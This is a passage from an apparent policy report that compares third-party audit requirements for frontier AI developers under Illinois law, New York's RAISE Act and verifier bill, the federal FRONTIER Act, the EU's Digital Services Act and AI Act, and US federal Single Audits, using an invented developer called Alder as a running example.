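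The first deadline is 1 January 2027. From then, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement covering its owners and contacts, and pay the agency's fee, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The agency can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. To set the fee, the agency has to estimate the cost of administering the act, and its estimates for 2027 and 2028 will show whether it intends to pay anyone to read the audits.

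## New York and Congress: proposals for access and follow-up

The Illinois offices will receive an audit report that the developer has redacted, and they have no clear way to see the rest. A bill in New York would let officials read the full text whenever they asked. A bill in Congress would have the auditors of the very largest developers send full reports directly to the Commerce Department, which could order a second assessment to check the first. Both bills would give officials better access than Illinois does, but neither expressly requires them to read the reports.

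### New York's law contains no audit duty

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, chapter 96 of 2026, doesn't require audits, though press accounts differ on this. It mentions outside examiners only twice. A large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the report the developer publishes with each new model must state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no third parties could probably comply by saying so.

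Some of the confusion may come from the law having had two versions. The governor signed the first on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The second version repealed and replaced the first, so articles from that winter may describe provisions that never took effect.

The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office must review developers' incident reports but doesn't have to review their quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. It can write regulations and may consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. That power probably doesn't extend to requiring audits, because making a company hire an outside examiner is a much bigger step than making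 it report information. An audit requirement would therefore need a new law.

### The New York verifier bill

Senator Gounardes introduced such a law on 15 May 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), each large developer would hire a "third party verifier" every year to answer four questions:

- Has the developer complied with its framework, and in what instances has it not?
- Where does the framework need more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance?
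- Do the developer's redactions in its published documents meet the legal test?
- Do the developer's statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings?

The first question covers every failure, not only material ones, as in Illinois, so a New York verifier would have to report even small ones. The second question deals with vague promises, such as one to assess risks "as appropriate". The verifier would have to point out that nobody can check such a promise, but the bill wouldn't make the developer rewrite it.

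The developer would keep the report for at least five years and let the office or the attorney general inspect an unredacted version on request. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, and the developer would have to link to it within another 15 days. Because the verifier would write the summary, the developer would have less control over what the public reads than in Illinois, though the summary would have to leave out trade secrets and security details. The bill would exempt the full report from public-records requests.

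At Alder, the invented developer, a manager let staff keep using a model that nobody had finished assessing. Under this bill, the summary might mention one late risk assessment. An official who asked for the full report could read that the manager had known about the delay. The right of inspection doesn't cover the working papers, so she would have no right to see whether the verifier had searched the access logs for other cases. "Inspect" may also mean that she has to read the report at Alder's premises and leave without a copy.

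Unless the New York office requests the full report, only the summary would leave the company. Illinois residents will be able to read a redacted version of the whole report, so New York's public would be less informed than Illinois's if the office never made a request. If the office asked every year, it would know far more than its Illinois counterparts. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the verification, and it doesn't require anyone to tell the office that a report exists before the summary appears.

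The office should be able to pay for this work. The RAISE Act already charges large developers pro rata for all direct and indirect costs of administering their obligations under its article of state law. The verification duty would become part of that article, so the charge would presumably cover accrediting verifiers and reading their reports.

Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, they could hire only verifiers accredited by the office, which would have to write the rules by 1 July 2028. Accredited verifiers would need expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave, a restriction that California's legislators considered and weakened. The office would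 have to specify how much access developers must give and the minimum contents of each report.

The bill went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. An identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), went to the Science and Technology Committee on 29 July. Neither appears to have moved since. The legislature's two-year term expires at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills in January.

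### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June. They later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive the reports and license some of the auditors.

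The bill sorts frontier developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A *very large* one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The lower tier would include well-funded start-ups with revenue below the Illinois threshold of $500 million a year. A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a research laboratory with no revenue would fall into neither tier no matter how much it spent.

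Large developers would need a compliance audit every year, starting a year after enactment. The wording is almost identical to the Illinois act's, both for the seven required parts of the report and for the 30-day deadline to publish a redacted copy and send it to officials. Those officials would be the Under Secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had opted in.

Four differences matter to an official who wants to use the report:

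- **Standards.** The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so developers would no longer write all the rules against which auditors check them.
- **Scope.** The audit covers only compliance with the framework. In Illinois, the auditor must also check the developer's public statements and transparency reports.
- **Auditor's access.** Auditors could see "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials, which would settle the argument over interviews that the Illinois wording leaves open.
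- **The full text.** A developer that redacts anything it publishes under this part of the bill must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Since it must publish the audit report, the full text would reach the Commerce Department.

This last provision is untidily drafted, because another clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general only a redacted audit report on request, as in Illinois. The attorney general, who would bring any lawsuit, would therefore have no express right to the full version held at Commerce. The bill also exempts the higher tier's assessment reports from the federal public-records law, but not these compliance audits. The Commerce Department would therefore receive a full audit report protected only by that law's general exemption for trade secrets, whereas Illinois gives full copies special protection even though its offices may never receive one.

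Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation. Alder's risk assessment was 18 days late, so the company could be fined up to $18 million, compared with $1 million in Illinois if a court there counted the delay as one violation. Alder would therefore have an even stronger reason to press its auditor for gentle wording.

### Judging whether safeguards are adequate

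Under the federal bill, very large developers would have to meet every requirement for large developers and also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally. It would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. California will designate IVOs, but developers there will not have to use them.

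The test is whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On the simplest reading, this compares expected values. Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass.

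Many people would not accept that trade-off, especially if the benefits went to customers and the disaster struck everyone else. A developer could also pass more easily by making its model more useful but no safer. The IVO would have to estimate the benefits, which safety evaluators have little practice doing, and the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments and could use them to resolve some of these problems. Otherwise, two competent IVOs could examine the same safeguards and reach opposite conclusions because one expected the model to do more to cure diseases.

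CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports this part but has not endorsed the whole bill. The company had not previously backed a federal mandate for outside assessment of AI developers.

### From the assessment to the company's reply

Suppose Alder grows into a very large developer and its IVO finishes a report on 1 June. In the report, the IVO finds that Alder's monitoring software now misses more than half of planted violations, and recommends repairing the software before staff continue using the newest model.

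| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The IVO sends the full report to the Under Secretary and Alder at the same time |
| 15 June | Alder tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 22 June | The IVO gives Alder a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate |
| 1 July | Alder files a post-assessment report with the Under Secretary, including the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment |

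Because the IVO sends the report to Alder and the government at the same time, Alder can't redact the government's copy. Alder could still influence the text beforehand, because the bill doesn't prohibit an IVO from showing the company a draft. The IVO must describe any material limits on its access, so the official would learn what Alder had withheld.

Suppose Alder replies that it will repair the software in the autumn and keep using the model until then, and the IVO finds this plan inadequate. By 1 July, the Under Secretary would have the finding, the plan and an expert opinion that the plan is inadequate. That is much more than Illinois will have, but the bill doesn't specify what happens next. Alder must state what it intends to do, but the penalty clause doesn't cover a refusal to follow a recommendation. The Under Secretary's regulations must address "circumstances mandating corrective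 action", which might fill this gap. However, the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may refer to the IVOs' failings rather than Alder's.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification to lawmakers in several states, welcomed the bill but criticised this weakness. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close known gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

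Between regular reports, an IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, that the fixes it recommended would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its fixes has become inaccurate or misleading. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the IVO has seven more to give an opinion. The response and opinion must reach the Under Secretary within 21 days after the developer receives the supplemental report. This duty addresses outdated audit findings, but it depends on the IVO noticing the change, so the bill calls for ongoing assessment.

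If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

### What the Commerce Department could do

An official who doubted a report could ask for its supporting materials, which both the developer and the IVO must keep for at least five years. Neither Illinois nor the New York bill clearly provides this access to working papers. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate findings, check whether a company had made the recommended fixes, or examine a significant change in risk.

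This would be re-performance by contractors. A licensed IVO would do the tests, so the department wouldn't need its own laboratory, but it would still need someone who can tell which reports warrant a second assessment. The bill doesn't require a different IVO from the one that wrote the original report, though choosing the same one would defeat much of the purpose. It also doesn't specify who pays, but a developer ordered to "obtain" an assessment presumably would.

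The Under Secretary, the attorney general or a participating state attorney general could also challenge a redaction in the public version as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to rule on it and could read the full report in private. The bill has no procedure for restoring the text, but a developer that kept an improper redaction would be publishing a non-compliant report and could face the daily penalty. Journalists and researchers couldn't start this process themselves.

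The Under Secretary's most important power over the IVOs is control of their licences. An applicant must submit its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must find every element of its plan adequate. Grounds for revocation include a misleading plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

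That last rule gives an IVO a reason to be strict even though the developer chooses and pays it. It may also produce very long reports, because listing every conceivable weakness is safer for an IVO than picking only the important ones. The threat of losing its licence has to be an IVO's main incentive, since the bill protects licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. They can still be sued for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, but the injured person must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers.

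The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days and would be entitled to a decision within 30 days of applying. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

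This would also be the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Alder's broken monitoring software might never qualify, because it makes a disaster more likely but not imminent. The Secretary could therefore be unable to order a repair even if the problem were well documented.

### No duty to read the reports, and little money

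The bill requires the Under Secretary to review the incident and catastrophic-risk reports that developers submit under one subsection, which is more than the states require. That subsection doesn't cover compliance audits or IVO assessments, and no other clause expressly requires anyone to review them. In this report's categories, the bill provides most of the powers of active review for the top tier but leaves their use to the Under Secretary.

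The Under Secretary would have to oversee IVO licensing, and it would be hard to tell whether an IVO follows its own plan without reading its reports. A congressional committee could fairly question an Under Secretary who ignored them. But the Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress would have to cover only safety incidents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of the IVOs, but the bill doesn't require it to check whether the department reads their reports.

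With five very large developers, the department would receive at least ten assessments, ten post-assessment reports and five compliance audits a year. A small expert team could probably read them all, but the bill appropriates no money and makes no provision for staff. Its fees may cover only the cost of registering developers, whereas Illinois and New York charge developers for administering their whole laws.

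The June draft would have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing office, hire critical technical experts at pay above the normal federal scale, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill has no such clause. Congress could provide money and hiring powers separately, and it would need to, because most people who can judge an IVO's methods could earn more outside government.

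A staff shortage could even stop the assessments from starting. Very large developers don't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence. If the office took two years to license its first such IVO, very large developers would not have to hire one for three years.

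### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill's most disputed provision would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets. States could argue in court over the word "new", but the sponsors evidently meant to displace the Illinois audit requirement. The provision would also preempt New York's verifier bill.

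A state attorney general could still opt in to receive IVO assessments and sue developers under the federal law. The opt-in clause appears to cover the full assessments as well as the redacted copies. The Illinois attorney general might therefore see more of a very large developer's audit under the federal bill than under the state's own act, but Illinois would lose the power to set its own terms.

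The June draft contained a broader ban on state laws about developing AI models, which drew strong opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the ban would have expired after three years. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July version covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date.

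On 19 November, Trahan outlined a rewrite that would leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that it would also expand independent verification, let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The second of these changes would meet Fathom's objection, and the new office could house reviewers. As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

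It may be hard to decide whether the Illinois law or the federal bill is more protective. Illinois has auditors check public statements, which the federal compliance audit doesn't cover. But the federal bill gives auditors better access and gives officials the full text of the audit report. A developer would have good reason to argue that the Illinois audit is weaker and must give way to the federal one.

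LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but very little time now remains before this Congress ends and the bill lapses.

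Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Democrats may prefer to wait and write a stronger bill, but a Republican president would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### The four audit schemes compared

The New York column describes the verifier bill because current New York law requires no audit. A very large developer would be subject to the requirements in both federal columns.

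| | Illinois | New York bill | Federal bill: large developers | Federal bill: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law; audits from 2028 | In committee | In committee | In committee |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with the framework and transparency duties | Compliance and clarity of the framework, redactions, public statements | Compliance with the framework | Adequacy of the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards |
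| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Government approval of auditors | None | Accreditation from 2029 | None | Federal licence |
| What the office receives | Redacted copy | Nothing unless it asks | Redacted copy, plus an unredacted one for the Under Secretary | Full report, at the same time as the developer |
| Access to working papers | No clear right | No clear right | No clear right | On request |
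| Express duty to review the audit report | No | No | No | No |
| Main follow-up powers | Lawsuit by the attorney general | Lawsuit; loss of accreditation | Lawsuit; emergency orders | Lawsuit; emergency orders; extra assessments; redaction rulings; loss of licence |
| Money for the office | Charges covering administration of the act | Charges covering administration of the act | Fees for registration only | None specified |

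## The European Union: platform audits and AI model reports

Since 2024, the European Commission has received legally required audit reports on social networks, online shops and search engines. No American office has yet received one on a frontier AI developer. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, the largest services must hire an outside auditor every year and send the complete report to the Commission, which can fine them. Under the AI Act, developers file reports on their most powerful models with the Commission's AI Office. These reports are not audits, because developers write them themselves, though often with some outside testing.

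### How a platform audit works

Article 37 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks whether the service meets every duty the act places on it, such as handling complaints about illegal content, protecting minors and keeping a searchable archive of advertisements. The service must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include effects on elections and public health. The auditor also checks compliance with any voluntary code the company has signed under the act.

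The company chooses and pays the auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 audits, lists the limits on that choice. An auditor may not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Firms can pool their expertise, so an accounting firm may bring in specialists. The company must give them access to its data, documents, premises, staff, algorithms and test systems, far more than the "materials" that Illinois requires. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, this must not get in the way of the audit, supervision or enforcement.

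The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. She needs reasonable assurance, the more demanding of the two usual levels, and must explain in detail if she can't reach it. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

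The regulation leaves the method to the auditor for most duties. It doesn't define a material error or set a sample size, though it forbids the company from interfering with sampling. Auditors may also use benchmarks the company wrote for itself. Zornetta reports that some of the big audit firms objected to this before the rules took effect, because they expected results that nobody could compare.

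If the opinion is anything other than positive, the company has a month to write an implementation report on what it will do about each recommendation. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes how it will comply instead.

Article 42 requires the company to send both reports to the Commission and to the regulator of the country where it has its EU base, and to publish them within three months. The company may remove confidential or dangerous details from the public version, but it must give the two authorities the complete text and its reasons for the removals.

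### Results of the first three rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) contains the most complete count of results. KPMG also audits several of these platforms.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
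| Single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are nearly useless to a regulator because almost every platform gets a negative one. In the first round, the average platform had to meet about 69 duties. If each duty had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, only about one platform in 70 would avoid a negative overall opinion (0.94^69 is about 0.014). A regulator has to read the conclusions on individual duties to tell a bad platform from a fairly good one.

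Counts of the first-round audit results differ widely. Zornetta's table adds up to 1,305 applicable points. Auditors found platforms compliant on 1,063, partly compliant on 93 and non-compliant on 39. They reached no verdict on 110, in 53 cases because the Commission was investigating and in 57 because they couldn't get enough evidence. Of the other 1,195 points, 89% were compliant and 3% were non-compliant, whereas KPMG counted 72% and 11% in the same 19 reports. The two probably divided the duties differently. Because their counts differ so much, the rise in KPMG's compliance figure from 72% to 79% is weak evidence that platforms improved.

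When Deloitte applied the fashion retailer Zalando's own method to its internal data, it got different numbers from the ones Zalando had published. LinkedIn's auditors couldn't verify its published figures because the company had no list of the systems that produced them. In the second round of audits, platforms most often failed in their duty to tell users promptly what they had decided about a complaint and how to appeal. KPMG counted negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of the reports.

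In the first round, Wikipedia was the only service to pass on all its duties, 77 out of 77. A year later, with the same auditor, it had the highest share of negative conclusions, 23%. Part of the explanation may be that the auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG then applied that opinion to every duty in the article. The first report should also be read with caution, because Zornetta noticed that it passed Wikipedia on using an official reporting template that was not yet in force.

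Companies are still publishing the third round. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says that the auditor FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI also found that AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods worked well enough, although it rated its own fraud risk as "very low". The reports are getting harder to compare over time because several companies have changed how they score risks.

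### Procedures checked, substance left alone

Systemic risk is the part of the DSA most relevant to frontier AI, since the law requires companies to assess and reduce large, poorly understood dangers without specifying how much is enough. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed how all 19 first-round reports covered it. Most auditors checked whether the company had a documented process and had linked each risk to some countermeasure, but they rarely judged whether the countermeasure was any good.

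For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact". At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of the three named a feature that had launched without a required assessment, because that would have meant deciding what "critical" means. They had no numerical threshold to check against, unlike the auditor at Alder, the invented AI developer.

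Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on documents from the company. Few compared a platform's transparency report with the Commission's public database of content decisions, though both describe the same decisions and comparing them could have revealed discrepancies. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also highlights benchmarks that platforms had defined themselves.

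### X changes its auditor

Auditors often give no opinion where the Commission is already investigating, so a platform gets the least outside scrutiny on the points where regulators most suspect a violation. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases, arguing that the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them, and notes that another scholar, Daniel Holznagel, doubts the practice is legal.

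FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first round, didn't follow this advice. It gave opinions on matters the Commission was investigating and was the only auditor that year to give negative opinions on systemic risk. Its findings included gaps in how X had assessed the risks of its recommendation system and its advertising. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

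X went from nine non-compliant points, by Zornetta's count, to none in KPMG's audit. Some of that may be real improvement, but a company can also get a better result without improving if it replaces a critical auditor with one that follows the industry's advice. The DSA's independence rules didn't prevent the switch because they limit how long an auditor may stay, and X wanted a shorter relationship. A rule requiring companies to explain a change of auditor to the regulator would have helped. FTI's harshness didn't ruin its business, however, since it now audits AliExpress and Pornhub.

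The practice continued in the third round, when KPMG gave no opinion on several of TikTok's duties, including the protection of minors, and Deloitte left out seven points in its audit of the online shop Shein. As of December 2025, according to Albert, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the practice. It could easily settle the matter by stating that auditors must report their evidence on such points even if they give no opinion.

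### What the Commission does with the reports

The DSA doesn't oblige the Commission to review audit reports. The official summary on EUR-Lex says the Commission and other authorities "can" take the results into account. The closest duty is in Article 35, which requires a board of national regulators and the Commission to publish a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks, based partly on what platforms file. That report doesn't have to discuss any particular audit.

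Legally, this is receipt-only filing, but the office that receives the reports is unusually powerful. It gets the complete text and can order companies to hand over information. When it suspects a violation, Article 67 also lets it demand information from the auditors, which could include their working papers.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) is the best evidence that the Commission reads the reports. It fined X €120 million for breaking three transparency rules. One of them requires a searchable advertising archive that outside software can also query through an interface (API). X argued that its auditor had given it a positive conclusion on this rule. The Commission replied that audits are meant to inform its supervision and that it need not accept their outcome "at face-value".

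The Commission then used the body of the same audit report against X. FTI's staff had tried the API and got an error message, and had written elsewhere that the search results were too hard for an average user to use. They nonetheless passed X on the archive rule, so an official who read only the table of conclusions would have missed the evidence of a breach on page 255.

FTI's audit of X can't have started the Commission's case, because FTI finished it in late August 2024, after the Commission had opened proceedings in December 2023 and sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024. The decision relies mostly on the Commission's own tests of X's advertisement archive and on outside research. One study looked for 250 randomly chosen advertisements that users in France had seen and found only 58% of them in the archive. The audit corroborated what officials had already found. KPMG's account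 of enforcement up to January 2026 also suggests that audits play a minor part, since it traces the Commission's 15 investigations to responses to its 58 requests for information.

X has promised a better archive and easier access to data for researchers. Since the fine, the European Commission has said that an independent external audit will assess these changes and that X will submit the results. This may be more useful than a yearly audit of everything, because the auditor has a short list of specific promises to check and the regulator is waiting for the results.

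On 4 December 2026, the Commission began evaluating the DSA and asked the public for evidence. It aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. The topics listed in The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* don't include the audits, though respondents could raise them.

### Model reports under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk, regardless of the developer's revenue, when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act doesn't require an outside auditor.

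Most large developers show compliance with the AI Act through a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the chapter relevant to this report. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

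Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and then a report for each model. In the report, the developer describes the model, the risks it looked for, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose, and justifies its decision to release the model. It must also state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles the proposal by Brundage and colleagues that audit findings should lapse when circumstances change, except that here the developer decides when circumstances have changed.

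The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later if it files an interim version. The Office's copy has no redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

| | Platform audit (DSA) | Model report (AI Act and Code) |
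|---|---|---|
| Author | Outside auditor | The developer |
| The outsider's task | Judge compliance with every duty | Test the model for particular risks, with exceptions |
| Regulator's copy | Complete | Complete, apart from national security redactions |
| Public copy | Report with confidential parts removed | Summary, if needed |
| Duty to examine each report | None expressly | None expressly |

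### When a developer can leave out the evaluators

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. It attaches their reports to its own, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explains why it chose those evaluators. The Code allows two exceptions.

The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Suppose outside evaluators tested whether Alder's last model could help make biological weapons, and Alder now releases a slightly improved version. If Alder can show that the risk is no greater, it doesn't need outside evaluators to test the new version. This saves scarce evaluators from repeating their work, but Alder makes the comparison itself. A developer that releases small updates every few weeks could end up with a model very different from the last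 one an outsider tested.

The second exception applies when a developer looks for evaluators early and can't find qualified ones. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty from having no outside tests when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because capable evaluators are scarce, this exception could apply fairly often.

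In both cases, the developer has to explain the omission in its model report, so the AI Office will at least know about it. Even when evaluators take part, they test only the model. The developer itself assesses, at least once a year, whether it followed its own framework, and no outsider has to check that assessment.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus has postponed other parts of the act, but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules on high-risk AI systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

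The AI Office has four main powers over model developers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and further information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access through an API or to the source code. It must first have found the developer's information insufficient, or be investigating a systemic risk.
- Article 93 lets it require corrections and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the market.
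- Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers range from reviewing documents to imposing penalties. If the AI Office doubts a model report, it can ask for the test records and then test the model. American officials would have comparable powers only under the federal bill, and only over the largest developers. The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and has set up a whistleblower channel, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

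In late August, the Office used its power to demand information for the first time. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday. One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

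The question about external evaluations is a good sign, because it suggests that someone at the Office wants to know how developers are using outside testers, and perhaps the exceptions. But a request for information is only the start of a review, and the answers are confidential.

The Office had less reason to feel confident before August. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. A model report filed at release would not have told officials about an incident that happened during a test months later.

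### ChatGPT's first platform audit

The two European systems will soon overlap. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA because it can answer questions by searching the web. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the additional duties. These include the yearly audit. The first platforms' audits were ready after a year and published three months later. If OpenAI follows the same timetable, its first report should be finished around the end of 2027 and published in spring 2028, before the first useful reports from Illinois.

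That audit will cover harms that the Illinois audit leaves out, including effects on minors and on users' mental well-being. But the auditor will have no general duty to examine whether OpenAI's models could escape the company's control or help someone build a biological weapon. In Europe, OpenAI covers those risks in its own model report.

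## Federal grant audits in the United States

Since the 1980s, the US government has collected audits from states, cities, universities and charities that spend federal grants. It receives about 40,000 a year, while the European Commission receives about two dozen platform audits. One audit covers all of a recipient's federal grants, so accountants call it a Single Audit. Unlike the American AI laws and bills, the rules require agencies to respond to the auditors' findings by a deadline.

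### Why Congress wanted a single audit

Before the Single Audit Act of 1984, federal agencies mostly audited grants one at a time. A city with 30 grants might have several teams of auditors asking for the same payroll records, while another city had no auditors. The act replaced most of these audits with one yearly audit of the whole organisation. The Congressional Research Service's *Searching the Federal Audit Clearinghouse* explains that the auditor reviews the processes and policies a recipient uses to manage all its grants and doesn't examine each award in detail.

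The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, supported the act. It still endorsed the concept of the single audit in *Single Audit Quality* (2007), though it had worried about the quality of the audits since the beginning. In Nextgov's *GAO and IGs find agency grant tracking is unreliable* (2007), a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes the grant rules, said the single audit was agencies' primary method of overseeing $450 billion of awards a year. In 2023 the government awarded about $1.1 trillion.

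### One report, from hiring to filing

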